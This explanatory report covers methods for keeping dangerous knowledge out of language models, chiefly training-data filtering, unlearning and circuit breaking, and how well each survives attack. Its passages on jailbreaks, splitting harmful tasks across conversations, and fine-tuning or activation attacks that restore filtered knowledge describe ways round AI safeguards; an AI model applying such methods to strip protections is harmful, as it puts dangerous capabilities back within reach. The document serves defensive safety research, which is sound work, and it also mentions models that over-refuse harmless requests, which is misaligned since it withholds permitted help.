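# Keeping unwanted capabilities out of language models before deployment

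## What it means to keep a capability out of a model, and why a developer might want to

Keeping a capability out of a language model means making the model unable to do something specific, such as answer expert questions about dangerous pathogens, while leaving its other abilities intact. Most safety training for today's chatbots instead teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the underlying ability remains. To keep the ability out, a developer can remove text on the subject from the training data, train the ability into one part of the network and then delete that part, or try to erase the ability after training.

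### How a model acquires a capability

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining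 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A network learns facts about kidney disease because encoding them lowers its loss on sentences about kidneys. If the training data contains no such sentences, training does little to teach the network those facts. For the same reason, a model's loss on medical text is a usable measure of how much medicine it has learned.

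Pretraining often ends with a shorter phase, called annealing or midtraining, in which developers reset the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and use a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. In the models built for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, this phase took up 50 billion of 550 billion tokens. A developer who filtered only the main body of text could easily let specialised material back in during this phase.

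Post-training then turns the resulting "base model" into a usable assistant. Developers show it sample answers, or have people rate its outputs and reward the ones they prefer. The model learns to refuse requests at this stage. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports. Someone who wants to restore a missing capability can fine-tune the model on the material the developer left out, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

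### Prevention, removal and suppression

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medicine as the test subject for its experiments, and medicine is a convenient, harmless example here too. Suppose three models all fail to tell a user which drugs interact with a common blood thinner. The first was never trained on medical text, because its developer took it out of the training data (capability prevention). The second learned medicine in pretraining, but its developer later altered the weights to erase that knowledge (capability removal). The third still has the knowledge in its weights, but post-training taught it to reply that it cannot give medical advice (suppression).

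The three models may look much the same in a chat window, but they differ when somebody tries to recover the knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, defines removal as complete when restoring the capability takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. The way the first model was built nearly guarantees that it meets this standard, to the extent that the filter caught the relevant text. Researchers disagree about whether any existing method can make the second model meet it.

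The third model falls well short, and some evidence suggests why. The DeepMind paper cites work describing fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities learned in pretraining, and other work finding that refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. This is roughly what one would expect, because training on refusals rewards a change in how the reply begins but does not penalise weights that still encode pharmacology.

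A model's capability is what someone can get out of it with serious effort, and its willingness is what it does when asked. These are separate things to measure, and the difference also affects which arguments a developer can make before release. What the DeepMind paper calls an "inability" safety case is an argument that the model could not help with the harm even if it tried. Once that is false, the developer has to argue instead that refusals, monitoring and access rules will work.

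O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but works poorly for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require such knowledge. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their results with less encouraging ones from other groups.

The forget domain is the subject or skill the developer wants the model to lack, and the retain domain is everything it should keep. The most important part of the retain domain is whatever is closest to the forget domain, which in the medical example means anatomy, nutrition and biochemistry. If the model lost all of biology along with medicine, the developer would have removed the forget domain but badly failed to preserve the retain domain.

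Separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge is hard because so much of it is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Training on virology papers helps a model assist with vaccines, and it may also help the model assist with causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that whether a given document counts as harmful depends partly on who reads it and why. A filter can't take this into account because its only input is the document.

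### Why refusals and filters may not be enough

The most familiar reason to keep a capability out of a model, rather than train the model to refuse to use it, is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to decline. Successful jailbreaks have used role play or hidden the request inside a maths problem. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly look for attacks and train the model against them. This helps, but a late 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. The DeepMind paper raises the possibility that this cycle never ends. It cites image classifiers, where after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers, anyone with full access to the model can still easily find inputs that fool it.

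A user can break a harmful task into small, innocent questions and spread them over separate conversations. Refusal training and output filters, which are separate programs that scan a model's replies and block some of them, can't catch this because no single question or reply looks harmful. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge still fails on the questions that require it, even if nobody recognises the user's purpose. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, which co-produced the study of the same name, gives the example of a model that never refuses a question about bombs but cannot help because it does not know how to make one.

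Even with this protection, a model can use information that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool fetches, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, lists this among the limits on what any training-time method can guarantee.

If someone steals a model's weights, output filters, usage monitors and account bans no longer apply, because they run on the developer's servers. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, but a little fine-tuning removes them. It also still lacks any knowledge the developer kept out of it.

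The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported for a Taiwanese news site on 10 November that the American startup Fireworks AI had confirmed that intruders gained access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. The company's first disclosure, in October, had not mentioned this access. Incomplete weights of customers' models are much less than a complete copy of a leading lab's best system, but the case shows that protecting a model depends on the security of any other company that stores it, as well as the developer's own.

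The developer of an open-weight model deliberately lets anyone download, run and modify its weights. Researchers can then study the model directly, small firms can build on work they could never afford to do themselves, and people can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect. But the release is irreversible. If a hosting site takes the model down, that stops casual users, but everyone who saved a copy still has it. A developer can patch a new jailbreak in a closed model for all users at once, but with an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. The stakes have also grown. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

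Keeping a capability out of a model has the clearest advantage when the model's weights are released, because almost every other safeguard either stays with the developer or can be quickly removed. This is also where people are most likely to oversell the approach. Anyone with enough suitable text and computing power can teach a model what it never learned. EleutherAI therefore claims "tamper resistance" rather than the stronger "robustness", hoping to stop people who are short of data but not promising to stop those who have plenty. Tamper resistance in this sense is the amount of data, computation and skill needed to restore a missing capability by changing the weights.

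A model can also stop refusing harmful requests without anyone intending it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction-following datasets could weaken a model's safety training. A company that adapts a chatbot to its own customer service might do this and never find out. An output filter would still offer some protection, if the company runs one. But if the model never had the dangerous knowledge, fine-tuning on harmless data has none to restore, and EleutherAI saw this pattern when it fine-tuned filtered models on Wikipedia text. Of the threats discussed here, this is the one where keeping knowledge out of a model depends least on other safeguards, because no one is trying to put the knowledge back.

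The last reason is that a developer may want to give dual-use knowledge only to people who ought to have it. A vaccine researcher and an impostor can type the same question, and a model that relies on refusals has to guess from the conversation which one is asking. DeepMind's paper proposes vetting users and their stated purposes before giving them access to dual-use capabilities. A model that lacks this knowledge by default fits well with that plan. EleutherAI suggests that a provider could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. This relies on the weakness described above, that a filtered model can still use what it reads. The provider of a closed model can use this weakness because it controls the database, but in an open model it remains a vulnerability.

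### Capability control as a goal of its own

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Their main reason is that alignment depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be inappropriate elsewhere, so an aligned model has to judge the setting. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control, as they define it, sets hard limits that apply regardless of who is asking or what reason they give.

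They sort the available methods into three levels, according to where in a model's life each one acts:

- The data level covers filtering, curating or generating the training text. The developer has to find nearly all the text that gives rise to a capability, and if the capability turns up anyway, has to pay for retraining.
- The learning level covers changes to the weights or to the network's internal activity, including refusal training, adversarial training and unlearning (further training or editing meant to erase a capability). These methods can often work from an incomplete set of examples, but many of them only suppress.
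- The system level covers everything around the finished model: standing instructions, input and output filters, monitors, rules about which tools the model may use. Some of these can give firm guarantees. Anyone who holds the weights can discard them all.

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to use all three levels together. Prevention and removal belong to the first two levels, so the rest of this report focuses on those and discusses system-level safeguards mainly for comparison. Gradient routing lets chosen data change only chosen parts of the network, so that the developer can delete those parts later. It fits best under the learning level, even though it takes place during pretraining.

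Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no separate control, because it would hold back whenever it should. They reply that a model's judgements about context can be fooled and that some harms call for a backstop. If the weights are open, whoever holds the model can also train the alignment out of it. The second objection is that knowledge in a large network is too diffuse and interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the knowledge harder to recover still stops most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. That seems right, and it shifts the question from whether removal is perfect to how much harder recovery becomes, and for whom.

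Their case is weaker on how much performance hard limits sacrifice. They conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment, and they cite models that refuse harmless requests as support. The conjecture is hard to check because post-training mixes alignment and capability control so thoroughly. If it is true, it also weakens their case somewhat, since a limit that ignores context restricts the vaccine researcher too. They acknowledge this conflict between safety and usefulness and list it among the open problems.

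### From image filters to scoped language models

By 2022, OpenAI had filtered violent and sexual images out of a dataset of hundreds of millions before training DALL·E 2, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that staff trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then improved them by having people label difficult cases. They set the threshold to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, even though this meant discarding many acceptable ones. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

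Filtering had an unintended side effect. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, against 6% for "man", possibly because the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often. OpenAI corrected for this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had removed disproportionately, which brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original levels. It later extended the same filters to the next model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

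In 2023 safety researchers proposed something similar, "safely scoped" language models. They argued that a model for high-stakes use should know what its job requires and little else. Part of the appeal was protection against unforeseen failures, since an ability the model lacks cannot cause one. The proposal covered facts, skills and tendencies. One objection was that a model with no understanding of manipulation might not notice when someone was manipulating it. Existing research on unlearning also did not fit the proposal well, because much of it dealt with privacy, such as making a model forget particular people's photographs. Safety required removing a whole subject, which a model could piece together from many harmless documents.

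Researchers took longer than one might expect to test the simplest version, which is to leave the text out and train from scratch. EleutherAI attributes the delay to money and secrecy. Most academic and non-profit groups could not afford pretraining. The companies that could were worried about competitors and copyright suits, so they hinted at curating their data without publishing enough for outsiders to judge the effect.

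## Filtering documents out of the training data

A developer filters documents by deleting those that teach the forget domain and training on the rest. Sorting them is hard because a pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, and people can read only a tiny sample. The developer finds out how well the filter worked only after paying to train a model on the remaining documents.

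*Deep Ignorance* is the fullest public account of the procedure. EleutherAI presented it with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The team filtered about 410 million web documents and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic.

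### Choosing a target and collecting examples

The developer first has to decide what the model should not know. EleutherAI chose the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test of roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote as a proxy for dangerous biology. The questions cover background knowledge that is harmless in itself, so researchers can publish their methods and scores, but every result below applies only to that proxy. A company filtering a commercial model would have to decide for itself which dual-use biology to remove, which EleutherAI did not attempt.

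EleutherAI hypothesized that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. To test this, it attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, which had trained one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to sway with examples of compliance in the prompt. These results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is modest because both models are small.

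Next the developer needs labelled examples of what to delete and what to keep. WMDP supplied 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology. A classifier trained without the general papers could learn to flag anything about cells.

Nearly all these examples were scientific papers, but the web is full of news stories, lecture notes and forum posts. EleutherAI therefore had a language model rewrite each proxy paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. A larger model labelled about 75,000 web documents, and EleutherAI added papers on subjects such as law and physics as further examples of text to keep. The training set contained 198,184 documents. EleutherAI kept all versions of a paper together, in either the training or the test data, so that the classifier could not score well in testing by recognising papers it had already seen.

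### A cheap screen and a more careful one

The most accurate classifiers are too slow to run on a whole corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, reports that running an 8-billion-parameter classifier over one corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The model's developers first narrowed the corpus with filters that need less compute, which reduced the total compute more than tenfold and still kept about 95% of the relevant documents. They were looking for factual text to keep, but a developer looking for text to delete faces the same compute constraint. In both cases the early filters have to catch nearly everything relevant, because the documents they miss never reach the later stages.

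EleutherAI screened documents with a list of keywords. It used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, and then to drop any term that was not relevant on its own. It kept only the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers. The screen flagged a document as suspicious if it contained two or more of these terms. This simple text search needs no AI chips, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

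The more careful filter was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that EleutherAI fine-tuned to sort documents into two classes. It reads a long document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains proxy knowledge. If the probability for any chunk exceeds the threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

EleutherAI used this second screen, the classifier, for only one of its two main filtered models, and only in the annealing phase. For both models' pretraining data, it deleted every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the total. The models differ only in the annealing phase. For the "strong filter" model, EleutherAI again deleted every flagged document, 9.36% of the annealing data. For the "weak filter" model, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and EleutherAI deleted 4.96% of the annealing data.

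Filtering took little computation compared with training. Training one model took about 3.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Filtering added 2.6 × 10²⁰, or 0.83%, when both screens covered all the data, and 0.61% when the classifier screened only the annealing data. About half of the larger figure came from generating synthetic examples for the classifier, which only has to be done once. EleutherAI thinks the percentage may fall for larger models. That makes sense, since training a larger model on the same corpus takes more computation, but filtering the corpus does not.

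### What a threshold deletes and what it misses

Precision and recall measure a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of deleted documents that belonged to the forget domain, and recall is the share of the corpus's forget-domain documents that the filter deleted. Deleting the whole corpus gives perfect recall but very low precision, while deleting only one obviously relevant document gives the reverse.

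Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 teach the forget domain. Three filters might do the following:

| Filter | Documents deleted | Forget-domain documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Forget-domain documents missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 84,200 | 9,800 | 74,400 | 200 | 12% | 98% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a low threshold | 40,000 | 9,500 | 30,500 | 500 | 24% | 95% |
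| Blocklist, then classifier with a high threshold | 9,400 | 7,500 | 1,900 | 2,500 | 80% | 75% |

The totals in the top and bottom rows of the example match the shares of pretraining documents that EleutherAI's filters removed in those configurations, and the blocklist's 98% recall comes from testing. The other inputs are invented.

Raising the threshold spares tens of thousands of harmless documents but leaves 2,500 harmful ones for the model to learn from instead of 500. EleutherAI preferred to delete too much, so it set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105. The filter removed a document if any chunk had about a 1% or higher probability of containing proxy knowledge. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed 2.02% of the annealing documents instead of 4.96%.

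Precision depends heavily on how rare forget-domain documents are. In the corpus above, a classifier that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would delete 9,800 documents correctly and 9,900 by mistake, for a precision of about 50%. If only 100 of the million documents belonged to the forget domain, the same classifier would delete 98 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, for a precision of about 1%.

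Safety classifiers can flag harmless documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over web text and then had a sample labelled again. Of 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe category, 2.7% received the same rating the second time and 61% were labelled benign. The false alarms included spam, source code and safety data sheets.

A classifier's published test scores may not match its performance on real training data. EleutherAI's blocklist had a precision of 58% on a test set of WMDP documents and 44% after web documents were added. Proxy documents made up about a third of that second test set. They are surely much rarer on the web, so the precision there was probably lower still. EleutherAI did not measure precision or recall on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have taken a huge amount of work. It inferred that recall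 was high because the trained models showed so little of the unwanted knowledge.

Some of the deleted documents support the suspicion that the filter's precision was low. Even though the classifier checked the documents that the blocklist flagged, the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. It also removed some French translation exercises, possibly because the classifier had been trained only on English.

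EleutherAI was surprised by how little most test scores fell when it removed about a tenth of the training data, and came to see deleting too little as the more common danger. That view is reasonable when the wrongly deleted documents are basketball articles, which are plentiful on the web, but less so when they are immunology papers, which are scarcer and closer to what a medical researcher needs. Rathi and Radford also cite earlier work on data cleaning which found that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting the whole document also removes useful text.

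### Replacing the deleted documents

Deleting a tenth of the training data leaves less text and, because many of the deleted documents are scientific, a smaller share of science. If the filtered model then does badly at biology, the developer can't tell whether it lacks knowledge of the forget domain or was trained on less biology overall.

It is easy to train filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text. EleutherAI went through the filtered dataset slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so they still had as many documents after filtering as the unfiltered dataset contained.

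Matching the mix takes more thought. For the weak filter, EleutherAI filled the gaps in the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared. These documents use the vocabulary of the forget domain but were classified as not teaching it, so they are good examples of the nearby knowledge that a filter puts most at risk. However, they also include any forget-domain documents that the classifier wrongly cleared, and using them as replacement text gives the model more exposure to that material.

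The developer can then train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. Because only the data differ, any clear difference in the models' knowledge comes from the filter, apart from random variation between training runs. This comparison is expensive. Each of EleutherAI's runs took about five days on 128 AI chips, and the compute contract for all the pretraining was $476,000. A second full run of a leading commercial model just to measure the filter would be hard to justify, so developers are likely to test on smaller models and extrapolate.

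### What EleutherAI's filtered models knew

EleutherAI measured the proxy knowledge with two versions of a test. The multiple-choice version gives the model a question and four possible answers. The "cloze" version gives it only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version. Each version omits questions that don't suit it. For example, the multiple-choice version omits those that other models could answer from the options alone. To measure general knowledge, EleutherAI used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

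| Training data | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter (blocklist alone throughout) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter (classifier added for annealing) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

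The filtered models scored at or barely above chance on the cloze version, but on the multiple-choice version they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. EleutherAI suspects that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the difference between the two versions. The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed so many exam-like documents that they were less used to the format. To test this, EleutherAI trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the proxy questions and the gap between them remained, so ignorance of the subject is the better explanation.

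Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak-filter model had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the difference came from a seven-point gain on one reading test, and there is no obvious reason why removing biology text would improve reading. Each result comes from a single trained model, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. EleutherAI's claim of no net loss applies only to abilities outside biology.

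A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model was weak in this subject to begin with. EleutherAI stopped training once the model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, to save money for more filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72%. These runs can't show whether the same filters would keep a much stronger model's score at chance.

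EleutherAI also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity when the forget domain comes up. Circuit breaking did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did somewhat better on cloze questions. Results were similarly mixed for prompt-based attacks. Against people who can only type prompts, filtering therefore worked about as well as circuit breaking, which needs no new pretraining run. The two methods differed clearly only when EleutherAI changed the model's weights.

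### Trying to put the knowledge back

To imitate an attacker with a copy of the weights, EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the same 24,453 proxy papers it had used to guide the filter. These papers were nearly ideal training data for the attack because the benchmark's writers had drawn their questions from papers in that set. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and covered about 305 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies in EleutherAI's comparison ran an attack longer than 3,000 steps.

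The filtered models learned from the papers, but by the end they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. The model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning, as one would expect if circuit breaking only suppresses the knowledge.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, even though the text was unrelated to the forget domain. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

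Filtering was ineffective against only one attack on the models' internals, which directly interfered with the network's activity as it processed a question. The attack raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the cloze version. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples.

EleutherAI acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Its runs took about 17 hours on two AI chips, and someone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for thousands more. It is more hopeful that attackers will struggle to find good training material, since it had a set of papers that experts had already assembled and an attacker might not.

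The filtered model's resistance to an attack using 305 million tokens does not guarantee that it would resist a better-prepared attacker. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later retested EleutherAI's released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, depending on the conditions of the attack.

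*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides the other reason. It trained models of up to a billion parameters on educational web pages, after deleting the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. This does not necessarily contradict EleutherAI's result, because the two groups measured different things. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, long before it knows enough to pass an exam. The unfiltered model's loss on research papers was also probably easy to match, because that model had trained on general educational pages. Even so, the result suggests that the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a capability is not fixed for a given filter.

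Glarou and Jaggi also used the deleted documents: every 50 training steps, they added one step that raised the model's loss on some of those documents instead of lowering it. With this addition, their largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens to reach the same mark, some 20 times as many, and its general loss barely changed. The extra step adds little work for a developer who has already filtered the data, though nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a commercial model.

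### When the answer is in the prompt

To measure how well filtered models use information in the prompt, EleutherAI had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy for one who had it. In the closed-book test, the filtered models saw only the question and scored close to chance. In the open-book test, the prompt included the abstract and they came close to the unfiltered model's score, though EleutherAI notes that they didn't quite match it. Some background knowledge therefore seems to help even when the prompt contains the answer.

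Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them resist answering even when the prompt included the abstract, because the method disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. The two defences partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, since filtering holds up better when someone changes the weights and circuit breaking holds up better when someone supplies the information.

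When EleutherAI fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences worked. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplies the information that the filter kept out of the training data. An attacker could realistically do both to an open-weight model, since anyone who can fine-tune a model can also connect it to a search engine.

EleutherAI argued at the time that this mattered less than it seemed, because a model adds little if a person could easily find the same information by searching. O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, he wrote that this view relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, AI agents were helping him enormously with programming, a skill he already had. By the same logic, a model that can read dangerous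 papers and work through them for days might help someone a great deal, even if every paper is public.

O'Brien now thinks that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that his paper was too optimistic. He also fears that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot, a large open-weight developer, has cut hacking data from a model. O'Brien's doubts don't overturn the measurements in *Deep Ignorance*, which showed that the filters kept the models from learning the proxy knowledge. But he has changed his estimate of how much protection that gives once models are good at using what they read.

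### Teaching false facts instead

Teaching a model falsehoods might help more than only leaving out the truth, because an attacker would then have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill its gaps. An earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had suggested that training can give a model false beliefs. EleutherAI had Claude rewrite the proxy papers in two ways. In one version, Claude changed names and numbers so that a non-expert would notice nothing odd. In the other, it scrambled the content thoroughly, filling it with references to school-level cell biology. EleutherAI then mixed these documents into the annealing data of filtered models.

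Training the models on documents containing false facts did not work. It slightly slowed their learning on the multiple-choice questions during later fine-tuning, but it did not help in the other tests and often raised scores on the proxy questions instead of lowering them.

That outcome is strange, because false statements about biology shouldn't teach true ones. EleutherAI suspects that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at guessing which answer sounds right. It also rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods in different papers didn't agree, and the models may never have learned a consistent set of false claims. A more careful set of fake documents might do better. For now, deleting the original documents is simpler for developers, and it worked better.

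### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues set out to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a wider target than EleutherAI's. They put most of their effort into the classifier and compared six methods.

The method that needed the least computation searched documents for names from a list of sensitive items. FastText, a simple program that learns which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful documents, needed slightly more. Another method compared how well two language models predicted a document, one of them specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicted it much better, the document was probably harmful. The remaining methods relied on a written description of what counts as harmful, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In one, the researchers gave the description to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, and asked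 it to judge each document. In another, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

They had no labelled documents, so they made some. Claude's answers to questions from WMDP served as harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as harmless ones. They then scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

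F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model was second at 0.94. Claude was far too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model for the main scan. They also tried combining the small model with the list of names, and running Claude as a second step after the small model.

The more important test was pretraining models on the filtered data. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught those documents. Adding Claude made the results worse. When the filter used the top-ranked classifier as its second step, it slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it.

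Chen and colleagues think the synthetic test was to blame, because it involved telling Claude's answers to one exam from its answers to another, and real web pages look different from both. They also suspect that harm is too subtle to capture in a short description, but that a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The two-step design may also have contributed. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, it could never raise recall, and any harmful document it wrongly cleared went back into the training data. The researchers read a sample of flagged documents and found that they matched the target, but this checks only precision and can't show what the filter missed.

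*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a similar case. Two classifiers of different sizes had nearly the same test scores but ranked documents quite differently. The developers did not discover that the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text until they trained on the documents the larger one preferred. A classifier's test score is at best a rough guide to how well it filters training data. A small pretraining run takes longer and costs more, but it measures how the filtering affects the trained model, which is what the developer cares about.

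With the small fine-tuned model as the filter, accuracy on the harmful-knowledge questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33% "relative" to chance. Someone else might call it a drop of 2.9 percentage points, and both descriptions are right. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores 25%. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that and the filtered model 5.8 points:

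(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model therefore lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. This relative figure is the better measure of how much knowledge went missing, because guessing alone would score 25%. But it can make a small effect sound large when the model is barely above chance. For a model that scored 73.7%, the same drop of 2.9 points would be a relative reduction of only 6%. The relative figure is also imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 0.4 points on each score, and if the two errors are independent, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

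The same formula can be used for a rough comparison with *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI's weak filter cut accuracy above chance by 50% on multiple choice and by 84% on cloze. The tests, models and targets differ, so this doesn't show that a list of keywords beats a trained classifier. The difference may well reflect how much harmless text each group was willing to lose. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which they found no significant drop in any of their tests of harmless abilities, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions that too broad a filter would damage first. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

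Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, leaving that for future work. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that filtering can reduce a model's knowledge with little harm to its other abilities, but it provides no evidence on tamper resistance. They suggested also filtering out papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or cheat in training, although people at Anthropic have since expressed doubts about filtering even for material about weapons.

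## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only a few lines of it cover the forget domain. If the forget domain is medicine, for example, a history of a port city might include a paragraph on how doctors treated cholera. Deleting the page would lose the history too, but keeping it would leave the medical paragraph in the training data. A token filter removes that paragraph and keeps the rest of the page.

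### What models learn from fragments

Models can learn even from stray lines. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had filtered non-English pages out of its 40 gigabytes of training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was inside English pages, such as an interview in which a man says that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". GPT-2 still learned basic French, which users could elicit by putting a few examples in the prompt.

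*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found foreign text in all six of the "English" datasets it examined. Less than 1% of the text was foreign, but in the largest datasets this came to hundreds of millions of tokens. Many of the lines checked by hand mixed English with another language. The model RoBERTa tended to do better at grammar in languages it had seen more of. These results may overstate how much stray text teaches a model about other subjects, because a phrase printed beside its translation teaches a language unusually efficiently, while a passing mention of a drug teaches less pharmacology.

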